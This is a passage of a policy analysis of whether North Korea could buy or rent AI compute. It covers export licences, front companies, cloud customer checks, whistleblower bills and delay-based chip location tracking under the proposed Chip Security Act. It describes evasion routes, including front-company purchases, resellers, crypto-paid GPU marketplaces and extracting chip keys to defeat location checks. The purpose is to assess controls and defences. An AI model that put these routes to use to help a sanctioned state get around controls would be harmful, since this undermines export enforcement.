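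The headquarters rule would help much less. It forbids an unlicensed sale if the buyer's ultimate parent company is in North Korea, but the server maker sees a Malaysian owner. The rule can be enforced only if a bank, an informant or an intelligence agency uncovers the connection, and then the server maker would refuse the sale anyway.

The data-centre control has the same limitation. The order is about nine times the threshold for significant compute, but the server maker does not know of any North Korean user. If North Korean engineers log in six months later, the front company will need a licence for the change of use, but it will not apply for one. Prosecutors could charge it with another offence if they found out, but the control would not have stopped the purchase.

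The result depends heavily on where the company buys.

| Where the front company buys | Does its declared story require a licence? | Who could stop the sale |
|---|---|---|
| New servers delivered to Malaysia | Yes | Officials reviewing the licence, the server maker, banks |
| Used servers from a Malaysian data centre | Yes | The same officials, if the seller applies |
| New servers delivered to India | No | The server maker and banks |
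| New servers delivered to an address in the United States | No, because nothing has left the country | The seller and banks, then customs when someone ships the servers abroad |
| Smuggled servers from a dealer in Shenzhen | The dealer needs one under US law but will not ask | Practically nobody on the American side |

Export licences have made Southeast Asia less useful to front companies, but they have not affected some routes that smugglers have already used. The servers that reached Russia in 2024 went through India, and Hao Global bought its chips from an American supplier.

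A hidden buyer with money faces the same legal tests as any other but can afford a more convincing front company. With $1.6 billion to spend, North Korea could have an intermediary buy a small data centre business that already has customers, staff and a record with its suppliers. It could also spread its purchases over several companies, each placing an unremarkable order. Both approaches would involve more people who might reveal the scheme.

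### Can BIS enforce the rules?

The quality of a licence review depends on the officials who carry it out. BIS had about $191 million for all its work in the 2024 financial year, and in 2023 it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Congress could give the bureau more money, but the November rule has increased its workload, because reviewers must now handle ordinary orders from five more countries alongside any suspicious ones.

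Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that the government has not shown how much diversion it could have prevented by enforcing the existing rules better. The Supermicro case gives this objection some support. A licence application would have given officials more false statements, but they would still have needed to visit the warehouse and check whether the servers worked.

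However, a licence requirement makes the applicant act first, by answering officials' questions and getting their approval before the servers can move. Without it, investigators must hear about a suspicious sale and then prove what the seller knew. The requirement is therefore a real help against front companies, even if reviewers miss some of them.

Unusually, BIS did not write the rule. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council ordered it and wrote its text, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that they had never seen this before. Treasury's involvement could help with front companies, because it knows more than BIS about hidden ownership and payments. But BIS will have to interpret and enforce a text it didn't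 write.

BIS's legal authority over rented compute is also uncertain. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from a policy institute, argues that current law does not clearly cover rented compute and supports a bill that would settle the matter. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier data centre deals significant but contestable. If a court sided with the data centres, BIS could still license the sale of new chips but would find it harder to control chips already abroad.

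### Costs, countries and displaced trade

The rule has already disrupted legitimate business. Companies have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the rule came out, according to SemiAnalysis figures reported by AIAIAI.FYI. Nvidia reportedly told partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks put related loans on hold. Some of this disruption may ease once companies learn how to get licences. For now, a front company in Malaysia would have trouble getting servers even before an official reviewed its licence application, because suppliers are turning away ordinary customers too.

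Supporters of strict controls can cite *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), which reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China, based on SemiAnalysis's data. At one kilowatt per H100, that is about 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggling through 2025 was less than half as much, though SemiAnalysis's figure covers most of another year and its full method is not public.

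The American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls Balancing National Security and AI Innovation* raises a broader objection, though it discusses two bills rather than the November rule. According to the paper, wider controls would probably hold back America's adversaries but would also limit AI development in the United States. That is a serious drawback to weigh against slowing China, and it is harder to justify for stopping North Korea, which would buy far fewer chips.

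The choice of countries can also be criticised. Bureaucracy Times points out that the rule gives no evidence of diversion risk for each country. The mismatched trade statistics and the fraud prosecutions are good public evidence for including Malaysia and Singapore, but the public evidence for including Brazil is much weaker. Leaving out India is also odd if the rule is partly aimed at Russia, though officials may have had diplomatic reasons or evidence they can't publish.

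Smugglers can move to countries that are not on the list. The rule lets the Commerce Secretary add a country after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, and governments that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions and tighter export rules. But US officials have to notice the new route first. In the Supermicro case, the alleged diversion went on for more than a year before prosecutors brought charges, and a state can buy 250 servers in far less time.

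If several countries adopted the same export controls, smugglers would have fewer countries to route chips through. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* argues that shared control lists, such as those of the Wassenaar Arrangement, reduce circumvention and put exporters on an equal footing. The United States introduced its 2022 chip controls alone. It can still claim authority over chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, so a buyer can't easily switch to a supplier outside US jurisdiction. It has less control over what an Indian trading company does with servers after they arrive, because the Indian police don't have to enforce US law.

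### Paying people to report smuggling

Licence officials see only what an applicant shows them, but a warehouse worker or an accountant may know much more. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay such people to report what they know. Senators Mark Warner and Mike Rounds introduced the bill in April 2025, and the Senate passed it unanimously in May 2026, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026).

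Under the bill, BIS would run a secure website for reports and protect informants from retaliation. Someone whose original information led to a fine would receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. BIS would have to open a formal investigation within 60 days of receiving a credible report and update the informant every 30 days. After the Senate passed the bill, it still needed a vote in the House of Representatives and the president's signature, and there was no sign of either by early December.

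The rewards could be large. The maximum civil fine for an export violation is generally twice the transaction's value. If the server maker in the Kuala Lumpur example ignored clear warnings, it could face a fine of about $275 million, and the informant could receive between $28 million and $83 million. The reward would be smaller if only the front company broke the law, because rewards come from the fines the government collects. A front company that has spent its money on servers may have nothing left to pay, though the authorities could still seize the servers.

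The bill's only new funding comes from fines, so investigators would face a 60-day deadline on every credible report without an assured increase in staff. Even so, it addresses a weakness that more licence forms can't fix. Singapore's server fraud case began with an anonymous tip, and a purchase of 2,000 accelerators would involve hauliers, electricians, bank staff and technicians who have no loyalty to North Korea and could report it.

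## Can a sanctioned state rent compute, and would customer checks catch it?

A North Korean agent with a borrowed identity and a working payment card could probably rent a few AI servers unnoticed. Renting thousands of accelerators for months would be much harder, because the provider would want a contract, a deposit and contact with the customer's engineers. The law has little to do with this difference. US sanctions forbid American companies to serve North Korea, but no US rule generally requires cloud companies to verify their customers' identities as banks must.

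### Where compute is for rent

Renting servers over the internet is known as infrastructure as a service. Customers run software and store data on machines that someone else owns and maintains, as the legal publisher JD Supra explains. The largest sellers are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Anyone can open an account with them online, but a new account normally can't start the most powerful GPU servers until the company approves a higher limit. Customers go through sales staff to rent a large cluster.

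Smaller companies such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius specialise in GPUs. Some rent single servers by the hour to anyone with a payment card, while others mostly sign long contracts with AI developers.

Resellers buy capacity from a larger provider and sell it on, so the provider may never learn who the final customer is. Reuters found in 2024 that Shenzhen University had paid a Chinese intermediary about $28,000 for an Amazon cloud account with access to A100 and H100 chips. The university could not have bought those chips without a licence, but renting them was legal at the time.

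Online marketplaces match people who own spare GPUs with people who want to rent them, and some accept cryptocurrency. In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal described a former bitcoin miner who had installed more than 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Brisbane data centre. A company in Beijing was soon using them. In some such deals, the contract identified the parties only by strings of letters and numbers, and the customer paid in cryptocurrency. A North Korean customer could pay for such a rental without a broker or a bank. However, many machines on these marketplaces sit in different buildings with slow connections between them, which makes them poorly suited to training.

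Finally, a customer can pay to use a finished model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, and leave the hardware to the developer.

| Seller | What the customer usually reveals | What the seller can see |
|---|---|---|
| Large cloud company | Name, email, phone number and payment card; company details for a large order | Chips used, hours, network traffic and the internet addresses of logins |
| GPU specialist | Much the same online; a contract and finances for a cluster | The same, and often the customer's engineers |
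| Reseller | Whatever the reseller asks for | The reseller knows the customer, while the cloud company may see only the reseller |
| Marketplace | An email address, or sometimes only a cryptocurrency wallet | How hard the machine is working, and possibly the files on it |
| Developer of a finished model | Email, phone number and card; sometimes an identity document | Every request and every answer |

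Cloud companies generally promise not to read what customers store or run, and customers can encrypt much of it. To the cloud company, a rented server that uses an open-weight model to write fake job applications therefore looks much like one that answers questions for a shop's customers. A developer that runs its own model for customers has a far better chance of spotting misuse because it can read their requests.

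### North Korean accounts that companies have found

This difference probably explains why most public evidence concerns finished models. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI said they had closed accounts tied to five state hacking groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The North Korean group had used OpenAI's models to find experts on defence in Asia and to draft messages that could trick people into giving up passwords. Google reported in January 2025 that North Korean hackers had used its Gemini models to research hosting providers and write cover letters. That August, Anthropic described North Korean IT workers who relied on Claude to pass technical interviews and then do the job.

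Security experts think AI may have helped the Binance hackers choose targets and deceive employees, but nobody has confirmed it (Constantin, 2026, *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*).

A Chinese case better shows how many false accounts a determined customer can open. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on the answers. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, few enough for many of the accounts to pass as ordinary users. Anthropic found the accounts by comparing their requests, information that a company renting out servers doesn't have.

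No provider has publicly reported a North Korean customer renting AI accelerators. But in 2023 the security company Mandiant reported that APT43, a North Korean spying group, had probably used stolen cryptocurrency to rent machines that mine new coins with no link to a theft. Mining machines are generally useless for AI, but the case suggests that a seller of computing power accepted stolen coins because it either did not check its customer well enough or ignored what it found.

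State hackers can also use someone else's cloud account. In the Bybit theft, they took over a developer's login session to enter the Amazon cloud systems of Safe, Bybit's software supplier. Checks on new customers don't catch this, because the provider has already approved the account's real owner. But the victim will usually notice a large bill, so a stolen account is more useful for a few days of work than for months of training.

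### What the IT workers show about identity checks

The best evidence on how well identity checks work against North Korea comes from its IT workers. An employer typically learns more about a new worker than a cloud company does about a new customer, since it reads a CV, holds interviews and often pays for a background check. North Koreans have still passed these checks hundreds of times.

In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, to more than eight years in prison for helping North Koreans get jobs at 309 American companies. Chapman kept the workers' company laptops at her home so that the workers appeared to be in the United States. The scheme used 68 stolen identities, an average of between four and five companies per identity. If employers could have warned one another about a false worker, many of those identities would have been useful only once.

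KnowBe4, an American cybersecurity training company, hired a North Korean software engineer in 2024 after four video interviews and a background check. The engineer had used a real American's name and a photo altered with AI. KnowBe4's security team became suspicious only when the new laptop began loading malware, and cut the machine off within half an hour.

Amazon's security chief said in December 2025 that the company had stopped over 1,800 suspected North Koreans from taking jobs there since April 2024. Another got in through a contractor and was caught partly because their keystrokes took more than a tenth of a second to reach Amazon's computers, too long for someone supposedly working in the United States. There is no count of those Amazon missed, so its success rate is unknown.

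Customer checks can fail with genuine documents as well as forged ones. CSIS's *Hidden Enablers* reports that Cambodia granted citizenship to a North Korean who had violated international sanctions. A cloud company that asked for this person's passport would see a real Cambodian one. North Korea also set up a fake company in the United States, BlockNovas, and investigators found that it used a Russian internet address. Reuters reported that BlockNovas was registered in New Mexico and listed an address in South Carolina that appeared to be an empty lot.

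An identity check would therefore stop careless attempts but probably not well-prepared ones. KnowBe4 and Amazon caught their North Korean workers because of how the workers behaved. A cloud company has less behaviour to observe, because a customer can rent a server and run a model without installing malware or attending meetings.

### The rules on checking customers

The United States has been trying to regulate who can rent compute from American cloud companies since 19 January 2021, when President Trump signed an executive order directing the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for their customers. The department published its proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), three years later.

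The proposal would have required American providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identities of foreign customers and their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* (2024). The National Law Review compared the records to those that banks keep. Providers would also have collected the source of payment and the internet addresses that customers logged in from. The Commerce Secretary could have used "special measures" to bar or restrict customers from particular countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Companies would have had a year to prepare.

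The proposal also required reports when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. This requirement came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which set an interim threshold of 10²⁶ operations. At late-2026 rental prices, reaching that threshold would cost about $220 million in B300 time, so a $100 million training run paid for with stolen cryptocurrency would have gone unreported.

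Public comments closed in April 2024. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked Biden's order, which removed the basis for the training reports. The identity checks are based on Trump's own 2021 order, but there was no sign of a final rule by early December 2026.

Even a final rule would have left large gaps. It would not have covered a Malaysian cloud company that had no connection to an American one. The checks were for foreign customers, so a North Korean could have tried to avoid them by using a stolen American identity.

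The Remote Access Security Act, an export-control bill before Congress, would remove doubt about BIS's authority over rented compute by letting it control foreigners' remote use of restricted chips, much as it controls shipments. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a Senate version in December 2025, according to the Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025). The House passed its own version by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, and the Senate sent that bill to its banking committee, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*.

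In June, Congress Docket's bill tracker page, *Remote Access Security Act*, still listed the last action as 13 January, and there was no sign of a Senate vote by early December. The bill will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 and expired the same way. Even if the Senate approved the bill, BIS would still have to write the rules on customer checks.

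A second bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) quotes Josh Gottheimer, one of the bill's sponsors, as saying it gives companies "the legal clarity they need to do the right thing". The bill would help a provider that already suspected misuse, but would not require any provider to look for it.

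### The January 2026 chip rule

The most detailed customer checks now in force apply only to H200-class chips sold to China and Macau. They come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which opened a licensed route for those sales.

To use this route, an exporter must send BIS a description of the Chinese buyer's know-your-customer (KYC) procedures. If the buyer will rent out the chips, the exporter must also list every intended remote user located in, or ultimately owned from, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. The buyer may not give remote access to military users or to companies on the US restricted lists. It also needs BIS's agreement to pass model weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the licence application. This last condition matters because a customer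 who has the weights no longer needs the chips that trained them.

Baker McKenzie (2026) advises exporters to start collecting their buyers' KYC records and lists of remote users. But these lists depend on what the Chinese data centre's operator knows and chooses to disclose. A North Korean IT worker who rented servers under a Chinese name would be listed as a Chinese user, and a front company in Dubai would not need to be listed at all. BIS says it will routinely check parts of what exporters certify, but it can't easily inspect a data centre in China without the Chinese government's cooperation.

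The rule is also narrow. BIS expected it to add only about 100 licence applications a year, and its conditions do not apply to a cloud company in Texas, Frankfurt or Kuala Lumpur.

The November 2026 rule on data centres is much broader. Its text, which Johnson quotes, requires data centres and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence on their customers", including checks for direct or indirect ownership from arms-embargoed countries. But it doesn't require them to check passports or the source of a customer's money, and rented compute needs a licence only above a size threshold.

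| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Duty to check customers |
|---|---|---|
| US sanctions | In force | No fixed procedure, but companies can be fined for serving a barred customer |
| January 2024 cloud proposal | Never made final | Would verify foreign customers and their owners |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House only | None by itself; would give BIS clearer powers |
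| Cloud Security Act | Introduced in June 2026 | None; would allow voluntary reports |
| January 2026 chip rule | In force | KYC description and list of remote users, for H200-class chips sold to China and Macau |
| November 2026 data-centre rule | In force | Due diligence on ownership |

Sanctions give cloud companies more reason to check their customers than the table suggests. Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) notes that the cloud proposal would have added to existing sanctions and export-control duties. The US Treasury can fine an American company for serving a sanctioned customer even if it didn't know who the customer was. In 2023 Microsoft paid about $3.3 million over software and services that had reached sanctioned users, mostly in Russia and Crimea. The Treasury found that Microsoft, which had sold partly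 through resellers, often lacked complete information about the final customers. The fine was tiny for a company of Microsoft's size, however.

### What a strong check would include

In a strong check, the provider would ask a company to name the people who control it and anyone who owns at least a quarter of it, then compare the answers with official records, which are often poor. Since March 2025 the US Treasury has exempted American companies from reporting their beneficial owners to the federal government, so there is no complete federal register of who owns companies like BlockNovas.

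Firms that set up companies for clients are another weak point. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested over 3,700 of them in 182 countries by posing as would-be customers. Almost half of those that replied did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identification at all. Some of the fictional customers had profiles that should have raised suspicions of terrorism or corruption.

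A provider can learn more by asking where the money comes from. A startup that spends $7 million on compute should have investors or customers who will confirm that they paid the startup. If the provider asks for their names and contacts them independently, a front company would have to invent a second set of people. If the customer pays directly in cryptocurrency, the provider can also compare the coins' history with the FBI's list of addresses. The provider can't do this with a bank transfer, even though a transfer looks more respectable.

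The provider also needs to decide which customers to examine. Examining only those above a size threshold spares students and small businesses, but a customer can stay below it by opening several accounts. The threshold therefore has to apply to total use over time, across all accounts that share a payment source, an owner or a device. A threshold works much better against training than against running models, because only training requires keeping the chips together at one provider.

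Once the rental starts, the provider can check the customer's story against how the chips are used. *Governing Through the Cloud*, a 2024 paper by Lennart Heim and colleagues, argues that providers can detect large training runs from information they already hold, such as the number of chips and the hours used, without reading customers' data. In training, all the chips tend to be busy for weeks and exchange a great deal of data, whereas demand for a public chatbot rises and falls during the day. If a supposed medical-imaging company started a huge language-model run, the provider would have reason to question it. A North Korean front company could avoid this by claiming to be a language-model startup, since such startups are common in 2026.

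Shared warnings may add the most to customer checks. In 2025, with the help of warning signs shared by other investigators, Anthropic blocked accounts linked to a North Korean malware campaign before they sent any requests. American banks can share suspicions about customers under a law that protects them from being sued for it. Cloud companies have no similar scheme for customer checks, so a front company that one provider turns away can apply to the next with the same documents.

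### Banks and exchanges have missed stolen money too

Banks have large compliance departments and have checked their customers for decades, but North Korea has still used them. In 2020, US prosecutors accused 33 people working for North Korea's Foreign Trade Bank of moving at least $2.5 billion through more than 250 front companies. Many of those payments passed through American banks that did not know they were serving the North Korean bank.

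Cryptocurrency exchanges have a worse record. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets global standards against money laundering, found that 75% of jurisdictions met its cryptocurrency rules only partly or not at all in 2024, according to CSIS. The exchange Binance pleaded guilty in 2023 to breaking US money-laundering and sanctions law and agreed to pay $4.3 billion.

The bank rules that cloud companies would be copying are still changing. In November 2026 the Treasury's FinCEN unit proposed three changes to how banks collect beneficial owners' details for business accounts, including how often they collect them, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026).

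Cloud companies are unlikely to be better than banks at spotting a false owner, but they don't need to be as quick. A bank that discovers a bad payment a month later has usually lost the money, whereas a cloud company can still switch off a bad customer's servers. If North Korea were cut off one month into a six-month training run, it would lose most of the compute it had planned to use, although it could restart elsewhere from the last copy it had saved.

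### Small rentals and large ones

The size of the order determines how many people at the provider will check the customer. The table uses the late-November price of $7.19 per GPU-hour and the same chip performance assumptions as the earlier estimates.

| Rental of B300 chips | Cost | What it could do | What the provider would normally want |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 chips for a month | $42,000 | Run about 200 AI agents | An online account and a payment |
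| 210 chips for a year | $13 million | Run about 5,000 agents | A contract and contact with sales staff |
| 1,000 chips for six weeks | $7 million | Train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 once | A contract, a deposit and technical meetings |
| 16,000 chips for a year | $1 billion | Nearly as much training as Grok 4 | Long negotiations and a close look at the customer's finances |

The smallest rental is practically impossible to police, because thousands of ordinary customers spend that much and a unit of North Korean hackers could replace a closed account within days. Fifty such accounts at different providers would support 10,000 agents for about $2 million a month. Opening and maintaining them would take some work, but North Korea's IT workers already manage large numbers of false identities to apply for jobs.

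The largest rental would be very hard to hide. Few companies have 16,000 B300s to spare, and some would have to build capacity for the customer. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought about 2,300 Nvidia chips for around $100 million after a Shanghai startup agreed to rent them. In a deal like that, the supplier's business depends on one customer, so its managers and lenders want to know whether the customer can pay for years. CoreWeave has told investors that customers typically pay 15% to 25% of a contract's value in advance. At those rates, North Korea would have to pay $150 million to $250 million on a $1 billion contract before training anything. If an American provider discovered who the customer really was, sanctions law would require it to freeze whatever money it still held and tell the Treasury.

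The 1,000-chip rental should worry officials most, because an AI startup with $7 million to spend is not unusual and the rental could be over before anyone had reason to investigate. North Korea could also rent a smaller cluster for longer. With 210 B300s, about the number at which the November rule's licence requirement begins, the same run would take just under seven months. Experiments and failed runs would raise the real cost to several times $7 million, but even $30 million is less than 2% of what North Korea can probably spend from the Binance theft.

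A 1,000-chip customer would still need people who could talk convincingly about the work. When a cluster fails, the customer's engineers and the provider's support staff have to fix it together, often on video calls. North Korean IT workers have passed many technical interviews, so these conversations would not necessarily expose them. But weeks of contact with the same few people give the provider a better chance to notice something odd than a form filled in once.

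### Privacy, cost and competition

Privacy is the most serious objection to wider checks. Cloud companies store the work of journalists, political activists and businesses with trade secrets, and some of these customers have good reasons not to give their names and login addresses to a government-linked register. European companies might also doubt whether they could lawfully let an American provider report on them to the US government.

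Supporters of know-your-customer (KYC) checks reply that a provider can count chips and hours without reading anyone's files, and that a high threshold would affect only a few companies. That is a good answer for large clusters but not for single servers. Catching North Korean users there would mean identifying huge numbers of ordinary customers, and the North Koreans among them would probably present someone else's passport. It makes more sense to exempt the smallest rentals and focus the checks on clusters big enough for training.

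The cost of checks also depends on how large a rental must be to require one. Suppose a thorough check of a company's owners and money takes $10,000 of staff time. That is about 0.14% of the price of a $7 million rental, but 20 times the price of a $500 one. Small providers would find even the checks on large rentals harder to afford because they have no compliance department, and a customer hiding its identity might choose them for that reason. Several providers could share a specialist firm to do the checks, as smaller financial companies often do.

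American cloud companies also worry about losing business. If foreign providers didn't have to ask these questions, customers could avoid them by going to a provider in Europe or the Gulf, and North Korea presumably would. Washington can reduce this problem by making customer checks a condition of selling chips to foreign data centres, as it did for H200 buyers in China. Foreign providers would then need similar records to get new American hardware. The condition would not cover chips they had already installed, or Chinese providers that rent out Huawei chips.

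## Would tracking chips expose a secret cluster?

Tracking could show that AI accelerators had disappeared from the data centre where they were supposed to be, but probably not where they had gone. It would not reveal a hidden customer who used the chips remotely without moving them. In early December 2026, no US law required companies to track exported chips, but congressional leaders had agreed to add a tracking bill, the Chip Security Act, to the annual defence bill.

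### How a reply's delay limits the distance

The best-known tracking method, delay-based location verification, relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a random number over the internet. The chip signs the number with its own secret key and sends back the result. The landmark checks the signature against the chip maker's records to confirm which chip replied. Because the number is different each time, nobody can reuse an old reply. The landmark also measures how long the reply took.

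Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. They have to go out and come back, so the chip can be no farther away than:

*maximum distance = round-trip time ÷ 2 × signal speed*

If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal traveled for at most 5 milliseconds in each direction, so the chip is within 1,000 km. If the chip needs at least 2 of those milliseconds to sign the number, at most 8 are left for travel, and the limit shrinks to 800 km.

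Most other complications make the chip seem farther away than it is. Cables rarely follow a straight line, and busy network equipment delays traffic. The landmark can reduce the second problem by sending many requests and using the fastest reply. Using several landmarks also narrows down the location, because each measurement gives a circle and the chip must be where the circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes this approach as useful alongside other checks but not sufficient on its own.

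For example, a server in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from Singapore, could reply to a landmark in Singapore in as little as 3 milliseconds. A server in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds over fibre, and one in Pyongyang about 47. A reply within 6 milliseconds would therefore rule out both Shenzhen and Pyongyang. A 30-millisecond reply could come from Shenzhen, or from Kuala Lumpur over a slow connection, so it would only give investigators a reason to look further.

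*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes this kind of tracking as "relatively low precision". It is good enough to tell Malaysia from China but less useful in South Korea. Pyongyang is only about 200 km from Seoul, so a landmark server in Seoul could rule out Pyongyang only if the chip replied in under 2 milliseconds.

### Can a buyer fool the check?

An owner can easily delay a reply, but that only makes the chip look farther away. Making it look nearer is harder. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) lists two ways to do it: using unusually fast private connections or taking control of a landmark. A fast connection can shorten the delay only so far, because even a radio signal through the air, at about 300 km per millisecond, would take at least 17 milliseconds to get from Singapore to Shenzhen and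 back.

The secret key is a more serious weakness. If someone copied it out of the chip, another machine in Malaysia could answer the landmark while the real chip ran somewhere else. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) notes that Nvidia did not design its key protection to withstand advanced attacks by people with physical access to the chip. Such attacks need specialised laboratory equipment, which a state is more likely to have than an ordinary smuggler. But each chip has its own key, so hiding 250 chips this way would mean extracting 250 keys.

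Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences, which are harder to copy than a key. In their test, many parts of a GPU tried to update the same counter at once, and the order of their updates served as the chip's fingerprint. They ran the test on 24 rented H200s, ten times each with two different starting numbers. Given a new fingerprint, their method identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time. When they took two fingerprints and used the better match, it was right every time.

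This test measured whether the method could recognise a chip, not whether it could locate one. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, far longer than the few milliseconds a signal spends travelling. An owner who ran the test just 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of 2,900 km. Tee and Happel recognise this problem and say someone also needs to check whether the fingerprints change as chips age, heat up or travel.

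### What Nvidia's software can do

Avellar and Grunewald report that developers have built a rudimentary version of delay-based verification for the H100, but they don't report how accurately it located the chips. Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own version, which estimates a chip's location from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers. It planned to offer this first on Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B300.

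In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

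The software was originally optional, so a smuggler could choose not to install it. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require specialist GPU cloud companies outside the United States to use the software, which can track processors for US government audits (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). A front company posing as one of these cloud companies would then have to explain why the software was not tracking its chips, but one that claimed to process medical images for hospitals might not face the requirement.

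### Inspections, registries and return requests

Delay-based checks work only once the chips are installed and connected to the internet. They can't track a server through a port or warehouse, where smugglers usually divert it. Physical checks can help there, but they cost more.

An inspector can visit a data centre, compare serial numbers with export records and check that the servers work. The Supermicro defendants' dummy servers had copied labels and serial-number stickers, so Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing whether machines run and verifying the identity of anyone who shows inspectors around. A video inspection is cheaper but easier to fake, especially now that AI can generate convincing live video. An inspector can make faking harder by asking staff to do something unexpected, such as open a particular rack or hold up a code.

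Inspectors also need to know where to look. In the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, concentrated on facilities Iraq had declared and failed to detect its secret nuclear weapons programme. A secret cluster would not be on any list of declared data centres, so inspectors would be more likely to find an empty building where the chips should be than the cluster itself.

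A registry would give inspectors a starting point by recording each chip's serial number, owner and location. Owners would have to report resales to keep it up to date. The November 2026 licence rule also covers transfers within Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, which should give BIS a record of legal resales there. Avellar and Grunewald warn that covering resales everywhere would require foreign companies and governments to cooperate with the United States, which they may not do.

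With a registry, BIS could also pick chips at random by serial number and tell their owners to send them to a nearby US embassy or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. An owner whose chips were in North Korea could not comply. If a company had secretly moved half its chips, four requests would have a 94% chance of including a missing chip. If it had moved only a tenth, 22 requests would have a 90% chance.

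Data centres already replace faulty chips, but not often. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American computing centre that found a replacement rate of about 0.45% a year, or nine for every 2,000 chips. A few random requests would therefore add noticeably to a small data centre's work, though BIS could lend replacements. The embassies would also need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake chip.

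### The Chip Security Act

The Act would require exporters to secure AI chips with some means of checking whether they had been illegally diverted to a "destination of concern". That term covers countries under a US arms embargo, including North Korea, Iran, Russia and China, and any others the Commerce Secretary adds. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered for the House defence bill in June 2026, gives the most detailed picture of how the Act might work, but the final wording may differ.

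Despite its reputation as a chip-tracking bill, the Act does not insist on electronic tracking. The Commerce Secretary could accept any of several methods:

- periodic inspections or inventories at the approved site
- regular confirmation by an American company, or another reliable one, that it still controls all the chips
- delay-based checks using a landmark server
- another method that gives "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip to a destination of concern

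The Secretary could require different methods in different regions. The Act would cover advanced chips and servers meant for data centres, but not gaming cards, ordinary processors or chips that remain in the United States. It does not direct the Secretary to require hardware changes or a "kill switch" to disable chips remotely. The Secretary could waive the Act's requirements if they unduly burdened American companies and certain other conditions applied.

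Huizenga's text allows a year before the main requirement takes effect. The table shows when each step would be due if the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026.

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on which methods to use | 210 days | Late July 2027 |
| Proposed rules | 270 days | Late September 2027 |
| Final rules and the requirement for exported chips | One year | End of December 2027 |
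| First review of possible improvements | Two years | End of December 2028 |
| Any improvements that the Secretary chooses to require | Two years after the review | End of December 2030 |

A state that already has the money could therefore buy many chips before the first deadline. That deadline is twice the 180 days in the original bill, as Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Rehman supports tracking and wants the Commerce Department to move faster than the law requires, but objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a company could prepare for them. That seems right, and the Supermicro defendants allegedly did prepare.

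According to FDD Action (2026), a group that supports the bill, Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced it in the House on 15 May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton led a Senate version. A redraft two months later, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), extended the deadline to a year and added inspections and company certifications as alternatives to electronic checks. Huizenga also drafted the *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) to attach the bill to that year's defence bill, but the amendment did not become law.

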